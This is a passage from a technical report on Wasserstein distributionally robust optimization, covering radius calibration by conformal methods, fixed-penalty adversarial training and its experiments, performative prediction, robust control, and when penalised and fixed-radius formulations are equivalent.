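The method assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The difference for the new task is then equally likely to have any rank among the $T + 1$ differences, so it is at most the $k$-th smallest past difference with probability at least $1 - \beta$. At 95% confidence, $k$ is 95 for 99 tasks. With fewer than 19 tasks at that confidence level, $k$ exceeds $T$ and the radius has to be infinite.

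A trainer may claim that such balls contain the true distribution in at least 95% of tasks. That rate is an average over tasks, so the claim can fail for particular kinds of task. The first step also requires the true distribution of every past task, which is normally available only in simulations. Without those distributions, the trainer needs an estimate of the distance that is rarely too low.

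Guo compared four rules at a 95% target. Regret is the true loss of the decision minus the lowest achievable loss.

| Problem | Centre and radius | Ball contains true distribution | Mean radius | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | Empirical, bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.48 | 0.678 |
| Newsvendor | Learned, uncorrected | 95.6% | 9.98 | 1.222 |
| Newsvendor | Learned, conformal | 95.5% | 9.96 | 1.222 |
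| Newsvendor | Learned, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.56 | 1.222 |
| Portfolio | Empirical, bootstrap | 0% | 0.029 | 0.00329 |
| Portfolio | Learned, uncorrected | 80.9% | 0.130 | 0.00329 |
| Portfolio | Learned, conformal | 95.3% | 0.138 | 0.00329 |
| Portfolio | Learned, fixed radius | 100% | 1.119 | 0.00329 |

In the newsvendor problem, the uncorrected radius already met the target, so it needed no calibration. The conformal ball was larger than the bootstrap ball and contained the true distribution more often, but its decisions were worse. The learned centre caused this, because the radius does not affect the order in this problem. The overall rate of 95.5% also covers a wide range, from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size.

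For the simulated portfolios, calibration raised the rate from 81% to 95% with a radius only 6% larger, but did not detectably change regret. The bootstrap ball contained the true distribution in none of the tasks, although its certificate held in all of them. The containment rates for portfolios are approximate because Guo replaced the Wasserstein distance with an entropy-smoothed version on 64 points. In ten cases where the exact value was also calculated, the approximation was off by 25% on average.

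Conformal calibration also depends on new tasks resembling the old ones. In another simulation, Guo used side information to predict the centre. Coverage, the share of tasks in which the ball contained the true distribution, was 94.7% when the side information lay within the range of the training tasks, 76.2% when it lay above that range, and 19.4% when the predictive model had the wrong form. With the empirical distribution as the centre, the corresponding figures were 95.3%, 95.5% and 68.9%. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change, a fixed conformal rule had 59% coverage and never recovered. A rule that kept adjusting the radius had 95% coverage and recovered after 123 observations.

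Guo's test on real stock-market data had only 12 calibration tasks, so the 95% conformal radius was infinite. Adding a heuristic safety margin to the learned radius worked better. For portfolios of 49 industries, the margin raised the share of months in which the ball contained a stand-in for the next return distribution from 77% to 94%. The yearly return after costs was 10.4% with or without the margin.

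### Conformal prediction instead of a ball

Conformal methods can also replace the ball. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares the two approaches on a problem with one-dimensional scores, such as the errors of a trained model. Given $K$ past scores, the user wants a threshold that a new score stays below with probability 90%, and this should hold for 95% of possible samples of past scores.

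Both methods start from the 90% quantile of the past scores, which is too low for about half of all samples. Conformal prediction uses a higher quantile instead. One formula raises the level by $\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)/(2K)}$, which gives the 93.9% quantile for 1,000 scores. The robust method keeps the 90% quantile and adds the radius $\varepsilon$ of a $W_\infty$-ball. Scores can move by at most $\varepsilon$ within this ball, so the worst-case quantile is exactly $\varepsilon$ higher.

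The conformal threshold is valid for every distribution of scores. A radius with the same guarantee takes more knowledge. If the scores lie in a bounded interval and their density is at least $m$ everywhere on it, the radius

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2K}}$$

is enough. For 1,000 scores that are uniform between 0 and 1, it is 0.043. If the density drops to 0.1 anywhere in the interval, even far from the 90% quantile, the radius rises to 0.43. For normal scores the formula gives no radius at all.

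A tuned radius can be much smaller. The paper reports these average thresholds for 1,000 scores.

| Scores | True 90% quantile | Conformal, simple formula | Tuned radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.900 | 0.939 | 0.931 |
| Normal | 1.282 | 1.550 | 1.404 |
| Exponential | 2.303 | 2.800 | 2.483 |

The comparison favours the tuned radius in two ways, so some caution is needed in reading its better results, which are clearest when high scores are sparse and a higher quantile is much larger. The paper uses radii that reach the 95% target in simulations from the known distribution, which a practitioner cannot run. It also compares them with the loosest of three conformal formulas. The tightest formula uses exact binomial probabilities and would take roughly the 916th of the 1,000 scores. For normal scores, that is about 1.38, which is below the tuned threshold.

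The ball has a clearer advantage in small samples. The simple conformal formula gives an infinite threshold when there are fewer than 170 scores, and the exact formula does so when there are fewer than 29, whereas adding a radius always gives a finite threshold. A practitioner can use the gap between the conformal threshold and the 90% quantile of the past scores as a first guess for the radius. This gap is about 0.27 for the normal scores in the table. A radius of that size protects one quantile, but the ball may not contain the true distribution.

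### A radius from a measured or assumed shift

If the radius is meant to cover a change in the source, the natural starting point is to measure a past change. A hospital could measure the distance between last year's records and this year's and use it as the radius for next year. This is easy for a single feature or score. With two samples of equal size, $W_1$ is the average gap between their sorted values and $W_\infty$ is the largest gap. If three scores of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5, $W_1$ is about 0.83 and $W_\infty$ is 1.5.

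With many features, much of the measured distance may be sampling noise. For example, two samples of 1,000 from the same ten-dimensional normal distribution are typically more than 0.7 apart. Practitioners can account for this by also measuring the distance between random batches of the old data, as Guan and Zhou did for their pathology images, and treating only a clear excess over that baseline as a shift.

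The certificate covers the new source if the next shift is no larger than the assumed one and the radius also leaves room for sampling error. The first condition has no confidence level attached. Conformal prediction needs the same assumption about the size of the shift. If the score distribution can shift by at most $\eta$ in $W_\infty$, both the conformal and the robust threshold rise by $\eta$. When there is no basis for choosing $\eta$, *A Unified Perspective* suggests varying it, which amounts to reporting how performance changes with the assumed shift.

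Even a correct radius doesn't ensure a good decision. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, assume that the trainer knows the original distribution exactly and also knows that the new one is within $W_2$-distance $\varepsilon$. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order $\kappa\varepsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ measures how sensitive the regression is to small shifts. Minimising the worst-case loss reaches this order when the model predicts one response. With many responses it can be worse by a factor of order

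$$\sqrt{\min\{\text{features}, \text{responses}\}} + \sqrt{\text{responses}/\kappa},$$

which is 15 for 100 features, 100 responses and $\kappa = 4$. The reason is that the worst-case loss includes error that no model could avoid, and guarding against it can distort the choice of model. Nietert and Kuhn show that minimising the worst-case regret instead reaches the best order, as does adding $\varepsilon^2$ times the squared spectral norm of the coefficient matrix to the ordinary loss.

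### Small and large radii as noise grows

van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, show what happens at the two ends of the scale. They train neural networks to recover sharp images of handwritten digits from blurred ones. The robust networks see only noise-free images in training, while the adversary may change the blurred image but not the sharp one behind it. An ordinary network with the same architecture trains on images with a moderate amount of added noise.

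The two settings, $10^{-6}$ and $10^3$, limit the transport cost plus an entropy term, so they are budgets in this report's notation. If we ignore the entropy term, use squared Euclidean distance as the cost, and scale brightness from 0 to 1, the larger budget would let every pixel change by 1.13, which is more than the difference between black and white.

At low noise, the small-budget network reconstructed the digits more accurately than the large-budget network, and its error was close to that of the ordinary network. The large-budget network produced smoother images, which lost detail at low noise but were closer to the original digits than the small-budget network's images at high noise. Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues also measured how much each network's output changed after a small random change to the input. At every noise level, the large-budget network's output changed least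 and the ordinary network's changed most.

Validation on noise-free images would therefore tend to favour the small budget, even if the network will later receive noisy ones. A trainer who expects noise can add it to the validation images before running the grid search. The selected budget then suits that amount of noise but may be a poor choice for a different amount.

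## Training with a fixed penalty

Most methods that keep a chosen radius need a loss with special structure, which deep networks lack. In 2017, Sinha and colleagues therefore gave up control of the radius, fixed a penalty $\gamma$ before training and minimised the average robust surrogate loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sup_z \big\{ \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z_i, z) \big\}.$$

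The trainer can process the examples one at a time or in small batches, as in ordinary training.

### The algorithm

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw an example $z_i$ at random.
2. Starting from $z_i$, take several steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost. Call the end point $\hat z$.
3. Move $\theta$ against the gradient of the ordinary loss at $\hat z$.

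If the cost is squared Euclidean distance, one ascent step with step size $\eta$ is

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \big( \nabla_z \ell(\theta; z) - 2\gamma (z - z_i) \big).$$

The loss gradient pushes the point towards higher loss, and the penalty pulls it back more strongly the further it has moved. Standard adversarial training similarly pushes the point towards higher loss, but uses a hard limit on the distance instead of a penalty. For the squared loss $\ell(z) = z^2$, an example at 1 and $\gamma = 11$, a single step of size 0.05 moves the example to 1.1, where the push and the pull are equal and the loss minus the penalty is largest.

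The model update holds $\hat z$ fixed, although $\hat z$ depends on $\theta$. This is correct if the ascent has found the unique maximizer of the loss minus the penalty, because a small change in $\hat z$ then has no first-order effect on that difference. The penalty does not depend directly on $\theta$, so the gradient of the surrogate is $\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; \hat z)$.

Sinha and colleagues used 15 ascent steps per example. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, about the same as other adversarial training methods of the time.

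### Why a large penalty makes the ascent reliable

Gradient ascent can stop at a poor local maximum unless the function is concave. A deep network's loss is generally not concave in the data, but subtracting a large enough penalty can make it so. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then cannot rise far above its tangents:

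$$\ell(z') \le \ell(z) + \langle \nabla \ell(z), z' - z \rangle + \frac{L}{2} \lVert z' - z \rVert^2.$$

Suppose also that the cost is 1-strongly convex in the destination, which means that it rises above its tangents by at least half the squared distance:

$$c(z_i, z') \ge c(z_i, z) + \langle \nabla_z c(z_i, z), z' - z \rangle + \frac{1}{2} \lVert z' - z \rVert^2.$$

Let $g(z) = \ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z_i, z)$ be the function that the ascent maximises. Multiplying the bound on the cost by $\gamma$ and subtracting it from the bound on the loss gives

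$$g(z') \le g(z) + \langle \nabla g(z), z' - z \rangle - \frac{\gamma - L}{2} \lVert z' - z \rVert^2.$$

If $\gamma > L$, then $g$ is strongly concave, so it has exactly one maximizer for each example. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to that maximizer at a geometric rate.

Squared Euclidean distance has twice the required curvature, so $\gamma > L/2$ is enough. For the loss $z^2$, $L = 2$, so the threshold is 1. This matches the earlier calculation, where the surrogate was infinite for $\gamma < 1$.

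A penalty just above the threshold makes the ascent slow. With squared Euclidean cost and a step size of $1/(2\gamma + L)$, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the best destination by at most $2L/(2\gamma + L)$. After 15 steps, at most 0.2% of the distance remains at $\gamma = L$, but as much as 48% may remain at $\gamma = 0.55L$.

Concavity also limits how much robustness the training can provide. Above the threshold, an example moves at most $\lVert \nabla \ell(z_i) \rVert / (2\gamma - L)$, so a large penalty protects only against small shifts. Sinha and colleagues therefore give guarantees for small to moderate robustness and describe the method as a heuristic for larger amounts.

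Some costs do not satisfy the condition at any penalty because they are not strongly convex. Plain distance, the cost for $p = 1$, is one example. Another is the square of the maximum norm, which is flat in some directions. Researchers use the maximum norm more than any other for attacks on images, and Sinha and colleagues offer a separate algorithm for it, but without the guarantee.

The loss must also be smooth. For $\ell(t) = |t|$ and an example at 0, the function $|t| - \gamma t^2$ has two maxima, at $\pm 1/(2\gamma)$, and a local minimum between them, however large $\gamma$ is. ReLU networks have kinks like the one in $|t|$ at 0, and finding their worst case is NP-hard in general. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve that joins the other half smoothly.

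Even for a smooth network, $L$ is usually unknown and changes as the parameters change. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the second derivatives of the loss at each training example. This test is approximate because the ascent can pass through points where the loss curves more sharply.

When the condition holds, the worst-case distribution is the dataset with each example moved to its own destination. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) uses the penalised form with a transport map that turns ordinary samples into adverse but plausible ones.

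### Convergence and inexact ascent

If the loss is convex in $\theta$ and the inner problem is concave, the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations. Deep networks are not convex in $\theta$, so Sinha and colleagues instead bound the gradient of the robust objective $F$, the expected surrogate loss. For $\gamma > L$ and a suitable step size,

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E} \lVert \nabla F(\theta_t) \rVert^2 \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{\frac{8 L_\phi \Delta}{T}} + \frac{2 L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma - L}\, a, \qquad L_\phi = L_{\theta\theta} + \frac{L_{\theta z} L_{z\theta}}{\gamma - L}.$$

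Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, $\Delta$ bounds how far the initial objective is above its minimum, and $a$ is the largest amount by which the ascent falls short of the true maximum. The constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ bounds how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters, $L_{\theta z}$ bounds how fast it changes with the data, and $L_{z\theta}$ bounds how fast the data gradient changes with the parameters.

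Quadrupling the number of iterations halves the square-root term, the same rate as in ordinary training of a smooth non-convex model. The term with $a$ does not shrink, so further training cannot remove the error from stopping the ascent too early. Both terms grow as $\gamma$ approaches $L$. If all the Lipschitz constants are 1, then at $\gamma = 2$ the smoothness constant $L_\phi$ is 2 and the fixed error is $2a$. At $\gamma = 1.1$ they are 11 and $20a$.

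A small gradient means only that the parameters are near a stationary point, so the theorem does not guarantee that training finds the model with the lowest robust objective.

### The experiments of 2017

Sinha and colleagues first trained a very small network to separate points near the centre of a plane from points further out, with a gap between the two classes. They set $\gamma = 2$ and compared their method with ordinary training and with the fast-gradient method, which perturbs each example in a single step. About 70% of the data belonged to the inner class, so a robust boundary should lie further out than the midpoint of the gap. Training with the fixed penalty moved the boundary further out than either of the other methods did. The boundary was also nearly the same in all directions with ELU activations, for which the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data, but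 it was lopsided with ReLU activations.

They then trained a convolutional ELU network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They set the penalty $\gamma$ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image (9.21). The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples. Every method reached at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed test images. Under attack, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one. The fixed-penalty network made the fewest, even under attacks measured in the maximum norm, although it was trained with Euclidean distance.

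The rival methods take a radius instead of a penalty, so Sinha and colleagues trained their own network first, measured the radius it achieved, and used that radius for the rival methods. This comparison somewhat favours the fixed penalty, because the rival methods limit how far every example can move and so trained against a weaker adversary at the same radius.

The fixed-penalty network's advantage shrank when the penalty was halved to about 0.18, which left more than 10% of the examples with a non-concave inner problem. In another test, the competing methods were trained with the maximum norm. All methods did about equally well when the training radius was small. When it was large, the fixed-penalty network did better on clean images and under attacks too small to see, but worse under large attacks, especially those in the maximum norm.

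The last experiment applied the penalty to reinforcement learning. An agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary altered the state that followed each action, incurring a penalty for doing so. Sinha and colleagues compared this agent only with an ordinary one. The achieved radius depends on the agent's current behaviour and changes during training, so they had no single radius to give a rival method. They then changed the physics and recorded how many steps each agent lasted, up to a limit of 400.

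| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These averages over 1,000 trials are the strongest results in the paper, because the training adversary did not reproduce any of the three changes. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment.

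### Later tests on larger networks

More recent results for image classifiers are less favourable. In *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu and Zhu (2025) compared the fixed-penalty method with ordinary training and with their own methods, which add random noise to each ascent step and follow eight moving copies of every example instead of one. One version also shifts weight towards the copies with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, and fine-tuned the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives test errors in percent and, for the Euclidean attacks, shows results at the middle of three strengths.

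| Training method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 10.80 | 6.35 | 55.38 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.98 | 11.66 | 6.27 | 47.76 |
| Noisy ascent | 0.92 | 8.56 | 12.09 | 21.81 |
| Noisy ascent with reweighting | 0.92 | 8.27 | 11.10 | 20.63 |

On MNIST, the fixed penalty gave no benefit over ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error under attack by about 8 percentage points without harming accuracy on clean images, but the network still misclassified nearly half of the attacked images. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 195 seconds with the fixed penalty, compared with 19 for ordinary training and 1,022 for noisy ascent with reweighting.

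Xu and Zhu attribute the weak results to non-concave inner problems. In a small experiment that supports this, they let each method attack an ordinary ReLU network already trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. Plain gradient ascent left the points close to where they started and barely raised the objective. With noise, the objective first dipped, which plain ascent cannot do, and then rose as points crossed the decision boundary.

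The choice of penalty could also matter. Xu and Zhu write the penalty as $1/(2\tau)$, and in a separate test on MNIST they used values of $\tau$ equivalent to $\gamma = 10$, 1 and 0.5. The errors under a maximum-norm attack were 13.5%, 13.3% and 12.9%, respectively. All three penalties are higher than the 0.37 used in the original experiment, if both papers scale pixels in the same way. But the error fell so little as the penalty decreased that a slightly lower penalty seems unlikely to reduce it to the 8.8% that noisy ascent with reweighting achieved at $\gamma = 0.5$.

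However, the comparison does not separate the effect of a better search from the effect of added noise. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the random steps alone add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 to every input value. The noisy methods therefore move the images much further at the same penalty, and training on noisy images can improve robustness. The higher clean error of those methods, 11% to 12%, fits this explanation. A fairer test would lower the penalty for plain ascent until it moved the images as far as the noisy methods do, or add the same noise to ordinary training.

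In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) accept that training with a fixed penalty is feasible, but object that a given penalty may be far from optimal for the radius the user wants. They instead fix the radius at 8/255 in the maximum norm, with $p = 2$, and use the small-radius approximation to decide how far to move each image. In this approximation, an image's share of the budget depends on the root-mean-square gradient norm over the whole training set, so they re-estimate that norm from a tenth of the training images for every batch. Training with a fixed penalty does not require this step.

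Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had already trained to resist pointwise attacks. Accuracy under distributional attacks rose for all five, by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points, while clean accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Accuracy under pointwise attacks rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks trained only on the original images, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three trained with extra data. The results show that a deep network can be trained with a chosen radius, at least approximately, but Bai and colleagues did not run the fixed-penalty method for comparison.

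Other methods adjust the multiplier to meet a fixed radius, as Blanchet and colleagues do for linear models. *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) combines this adjustment with gradient ascent, for random processes that carry one distribution into another. *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (2025) combines it with entropic smoothing. These methods solve the penalised inner problem as one step in solving the fixed-radius problem.

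### Data that respond to the model

A fixed penalty is most useful where a ball would complicate an already difficult problem, such as performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data. For example, when a bank scores loan applicants, applicants adjust whatever the score rewards. The bank then retrains on the new data, and applicants adjust again. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, look for a stable model, one that is optimal for the data its own deployment produces.

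In each round the bank has only a sample of the new data, so Wang and colleagues start from a Wasserstein ball around that sample, then replace the ball with a penalty to make the problem tractable. Their algorithm moves each sampled applicant to the worst point under that penalty, retrains the model on the moved points, deploys it and repeats.

They also let the penalty depend on the model, which can help in logistic regression, for example. With labels fixed, the curvature of the logistic loss in the features can reach $\lVert \theta \rVert^2 / 4$, so a penalty that is high enough at the start of training can become too low as the weights grow. The penalty in their main simulations is $30 + 0.1\lVert \theta \rVert^2$. With squared Euclidean cost, this keeps the inner problem concave for weight vectors up to a length of about 35, whereas a constant penalty of 30 guarantees this only up to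 about 15.

When the penalty depends on the model, training can favour larger weights merely because they increase the penalty on movement, which lowers the surrogate loss. Wang and colleagues limit this effect by assuming that the loss is curved enough in $\theta$ to outweigh the curvature that the changing penalty introduces.

If the inner problem is also strongly concave and the data respond weakly enough to the model, the distance to the stable model shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Inexact ascent again leaves an error that more rounds cannot remove, so the models settle in a neighbourhood of the stable one.

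Wang and colleagues simulated the process with a public credit dataset in which applicants could change three features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within 20 rounds at all four response strengths tested. When applicants did not respond, ordinary training was more accurate after deployment than robust training. When they did respond, the Wasserstein method was more accurate than ordinary training, but so was a method based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The simulation therefore supports robust training in general more than the transport cost in particular. Accuracy fell slightly as the penalty increased.

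### Control with unknown noise

In linear-quadratic control, a controller steers a system whose next state is a linear function of the current state, the control input and random noise. The controller chooses inputs to keep a quadratic cost low over a fixed number of time steps. If the noise distribution is known, it can work backwards from the last step with the Riccati recursion, which updates one matrix per step.

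Zhang, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem*, assume that the controller has only samples of the noise. A $W_2$-ball around the samples would require dynamic programming over distributions, which they consider too computationally demanding in high dimensions. They instead penalize squared $W_2$-distance at each time step, which preserves the backward recursion.

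Let $D$ be the matrix through which the noise $w$ enters the state, let $y$ be the next state without noise, and let $x^\top P x$ be the future cost from state $x$. If we leave out linear and constant terms, the adversary's problem for a noise sample $\hat w$ is

$$\sup_w \big\{ (y + Dw)^\top P\, (y + Dw) - \gamma \lVert w - \hat w \rVert^2 \big\}.$$

This is strongly concave exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top P D$. The solution then has a closed form,

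$$w^* = (\gamma I - D^\top P D)^{-1} (D^\top P y + \gamma \hat w),$$

and no gradient ascent is necessary. The future cost stays quadratic after each backward step, so a modified Riccati recursion gives the optimal controller, whose input is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

The threshold for the penalty can rise with the number of time steps because $P$ depends on $\gamma$ and on the steps that remain. Take a system with one state variable and all coefficients equal to 1. The recursion is then

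$$P_t = 1 + \frac{P_{t+1}}{1 + (1 - 1/\gamma) P_{t+1}},$$

starting from 1 at the end. A penalty of 1.5 is high enough for a single step. With two steps, $P$ reaches 1.75, and the adversary can make the cost infinite. A penalty of 2 works for any number of steps, since $P$ approaches 2 but never reaches it.

Zhang and colleagues also relate the result to a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. For a suitable penalty, the worst-case cost per time step over the ball is at most $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ plus the optimal penalised cost per time step. This is the weak-duality upper bound, applied to a controller instead of a predictive model.

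## What a fixed penalty gives up and what can be recovered

Fixing $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving data but not how far the adversary will move it. That distance depends on the model, the data and the scale of the loss. The trainer can measure it after training and also obtain the exact worst-case loss on the training data for that distance. Achieving a radius chosen in advance takes more work.

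### One penalty, many radii

Take the loss $az^2$ on the real line, squared distance as the cost, and data with mean square 1. The coefficient $a$ stands for the model, and a larger $a$ means a steeper loss. If $\gamma > a$, the loss minus the penalty is largest when an example at $z$ moves to $\gamma z/(\gamma - a)$, a distance of $a|z|/(\gamma - a)$. The achieved radius is therefore

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{a}{\gamma - a}.$$

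If $\gamma \le a$, moving further always raises the loss by more than it raises the penalty, so the radius is unbounded. To hold the radius at 0.5 instead, the multiplier must satisfy $a/(\lambda - a) = 0.5$, which gives $\lambda = 3a$.

| Coefficient $a$ | Achieved radius at $\gamma = 2$ | Multiplier for a radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 or more | Unbounded | $3a$ |

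Tripling the coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the achieved radius by nine.

With a fixed penalty, the achieved radius changes during training because it depends on the model. Suppose that a response equals a feature plus independent noise of variance 0.25, that the feature has mean square 1, and that the model predicts $wx$, with root-mean-square error $s = \sqrt{(1 - w)^2 + 0.25}$. With squared loss and an adversary that can move only the feature, the average surrogate is $\gamma s^2/(\gamma - w^2)$ and the achieved radius is $ws/(\gamma - w^2)$ for $w \ge 0$. If training starts from $w = 0$ with $\gamma = 2$, the radius rises from zero to 0.12 at $w = 0.25$, 0.20 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.33 at the solution, $w = 0.82$.

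Sinha and colleagues attacked five networks trained on handwritten digits, each by a different method, and measured the achieved budget on test images. At the same attack penalty, the budgets differed by orders of magnitude, and the network trained with a fixed penalty had the smallest. A small achieved radius can therefore mean that training has flattened the loss, even if the penalty is low.

Wang and colleagues write that the penalty is "generally" inversely related to the size of the ambiguity set. This holds for a single model, but across models a higher penalty can go with a larger radius. In the table's example, a penalty of 2 gives a radius of 3 for $a = 1.5$, while a penalty of 1.5 gives a radius of 0.5 for $a = 0.5$. Their model-dependent penalty could in principle hold the radius constant, as a penalty of $3a$ does in this example. However, the dual formula for a fixed radius also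 contains the term $\lambda\rho$, which adds more to the objective as the multiplier $\lambda$ rises. Without this term, training can lower the objective simply by raising the penalty, a side effect that Wang and colleagues have to limit by assumption.

### The scale of the loss

Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every model's worst-case loss over a given ball by ten. The ranking of the models stays the same, and so does the solution of the fixed-radius problem. With a fixed penalty,

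$$\sup_z \big\{ 10\,\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z_i, z) \big\} = 10 \sup_z \Big\{ \ell(\theta; z) - \frac{\gamma}{10}\, c(z_i, z) \Big\},$$

so the trainer gets the solution that previously belonged to a penalty ten times lower. In the regression example, $w$ falls from 0.82 to 0.15 and the achieved radius rises from 0.33 to 0.86. To keep the old solution, the trainer has to multiply $\gamma$ by ten as well.

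Such changes of scale are easy to make by accident. Cross-entropy measured in bits is 1.44 times cross-entropy measured in nats, and a loss summed over 100 outputs is 100 times the average.

The right $\gamma$ also depends on the units of the data. For their digit network, Sinha and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.04 times the average norm of an image. Storing the same pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies squared distances by $255^2$, so $\gamma$ should be divided by $255^2$ to leave the problem unchanged. The rule instead multiplies $\gamma$ by 255, which makes it about 17 million times too high. A trainer therefore cannot copy the 0.04 to another dataset or scale.

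### Are the two problems equivalent?

One reply is that none of this matters, because a penalty is just a Lagrange multiplier and each fixed-penalty problem is some fixed-radius problem in disguise. For losses that are convex in the parameters, this is essentially correct. Write $\Phi(\theta, \lambda)$ for the average surrogate loss and

$$h(\lambda) = \min_\theta \Phi(\theta, \lambda)$$

for its lowest value at a given multiplier. The average surrogate is jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\lambda$, the property that Blanchet and colleagues use to optimise both together. Minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables leaves a convex function of the other, so $h$ is convex. It also never increases, because a higher price cannot raise the surrogate.

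Let $\theta_\gamma$ solve the fixed-penalty problem, and suppose that $h$ is finite on both sides of $\gamma$. Then $h$ has a tangent at $\gamma$ that lies on or below it everywhere. Call the slope of this tangent $-\rho$. For every $\theta$ and $\lambda$,

$$\Phi(\theta, \lambda) \ge h(\lambda) \ge h(\gamma) - \rho(\lambda - \gamma) = \Phi(\theta_\gamma, \gamma) - \rho(\lambda - \gamma).$$

Adding $\lambda\rho$ to both ends gives

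$$\lambda\rho + \Phi(\theta, \lambda) \ge \gamma\rho + \Phi(\theta_\gamma, \gamma).$$

The left-hand side is the dual objective of the fixed-radius problem with budget $\rho$, and the pair $(\theta_\gamma, \gamma)$ minimises it. The model $\theta_\gamma$ therefore solves that problem if $\rho > 0$. When every example has a single best destination, the slope of $\Phi(\theta_\gamma, \cdot)$ at $\gamma$ is minus the average transport cost, so $\rho$ is the achieved budget.

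In the regression example, the fixed-radius problem minimises $s + \varepsilon |w|$. With $\varepsilon = 0.33$, the minimum is at $w = 0.82$, the same solution as with the penalty $\gamma = 2$, but the trainer needs that solution to compute that value of $\varepsilon$.

For a linear classifier with $p = 1$, unbounded features and fixed labels, the surrogate is the ordinary loss if $\gamma \ge \lVert w \rVert_*$ and infinite otherwise. The fixed-penalty problem therefore minimises the average loss subject to $\lVert w \rVert_* \le \gamma$, while the fixed-radius problem adds $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$ to the average loss. By the familiar equivalence between constraining a norm and penalising it, the two problems give the same set of solutions as $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ vary, but no simple formula converts one number into the other. Here the trainer cannot compute the radius from the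 worst-case destinations, because they are not unique when the constraint binds. The matching radius is the rate at which the minimum average loss falls as $\gamma$ increases.

The argument does not depend on transport costs. Guan, Liang and Ma (2025), in *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims under Distributional Ambiguity*, measure ambiguity with a divergence instead and link constrained and penalised versions of an investment problem. Their utility function, which is strictly concave in the investor's wealth, takes the place of the convex loss.

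### Where the equivalence fails

For neural networks, Bai and colleagues say only that a fixed multiplier may be optimal for some budget. It may also be optimal for none. Keep the same data and cost, and consider the family of losses

$$\ell(\theta; z) = \theta z^2 + 6 - 2\theta - \theta^2, \qquad 0.5 \le \theta \le 1.5,$$

which is concave in $\theta$. At radius $\varepsilon$ the worst-case loss is $\theta(1 + \varepsilon)^2 + 6 - 2\theta - \theta^2$. This is also concave in $\theta$, so the best model is always at one end of the range. With a fixed penalty of 2, the objective is $2\theta/(2 - \theta) + 6 - 2\theta - \theta^2$, and its minimum is in the middle, at $\theta = 1$.

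| $\theta$ | Objective at $\gamma = 2$ | Worst case, radius 0.5 | Worst case, radius 1 | Worst case, radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.42 | 5.88 | 6.75 | 7.88 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 7.00 | 9.25 |
| 1.5 | 6.75 | 4.13 | 6.75 | 10.13 |

No choice of radius leads to $\theta = 1$. The achieved radius of $\theta = 1$ is 1, and at that radius it has the highest worst-case loss in the family.

This happens because the penalised objective compares models at different radii. The adversary moves the data by 3 against $\theta = 1.5$, by 1 against $\theta = 1$ and by 1/3 against $\theta = 0.5$. The model $\theta = 1.5$ does well at radius 1 but scores badly because the penalised objective evaluates it at radius 3. This example could not occur if the loss were convex in $\theta$, because the loss at $\theta = 1$ would then be at most the average of the losses at $\theta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1.5$.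 That average is $z^2 + 2.75$, and the loss at $\theta = 1$ is $z^2 + 3$.
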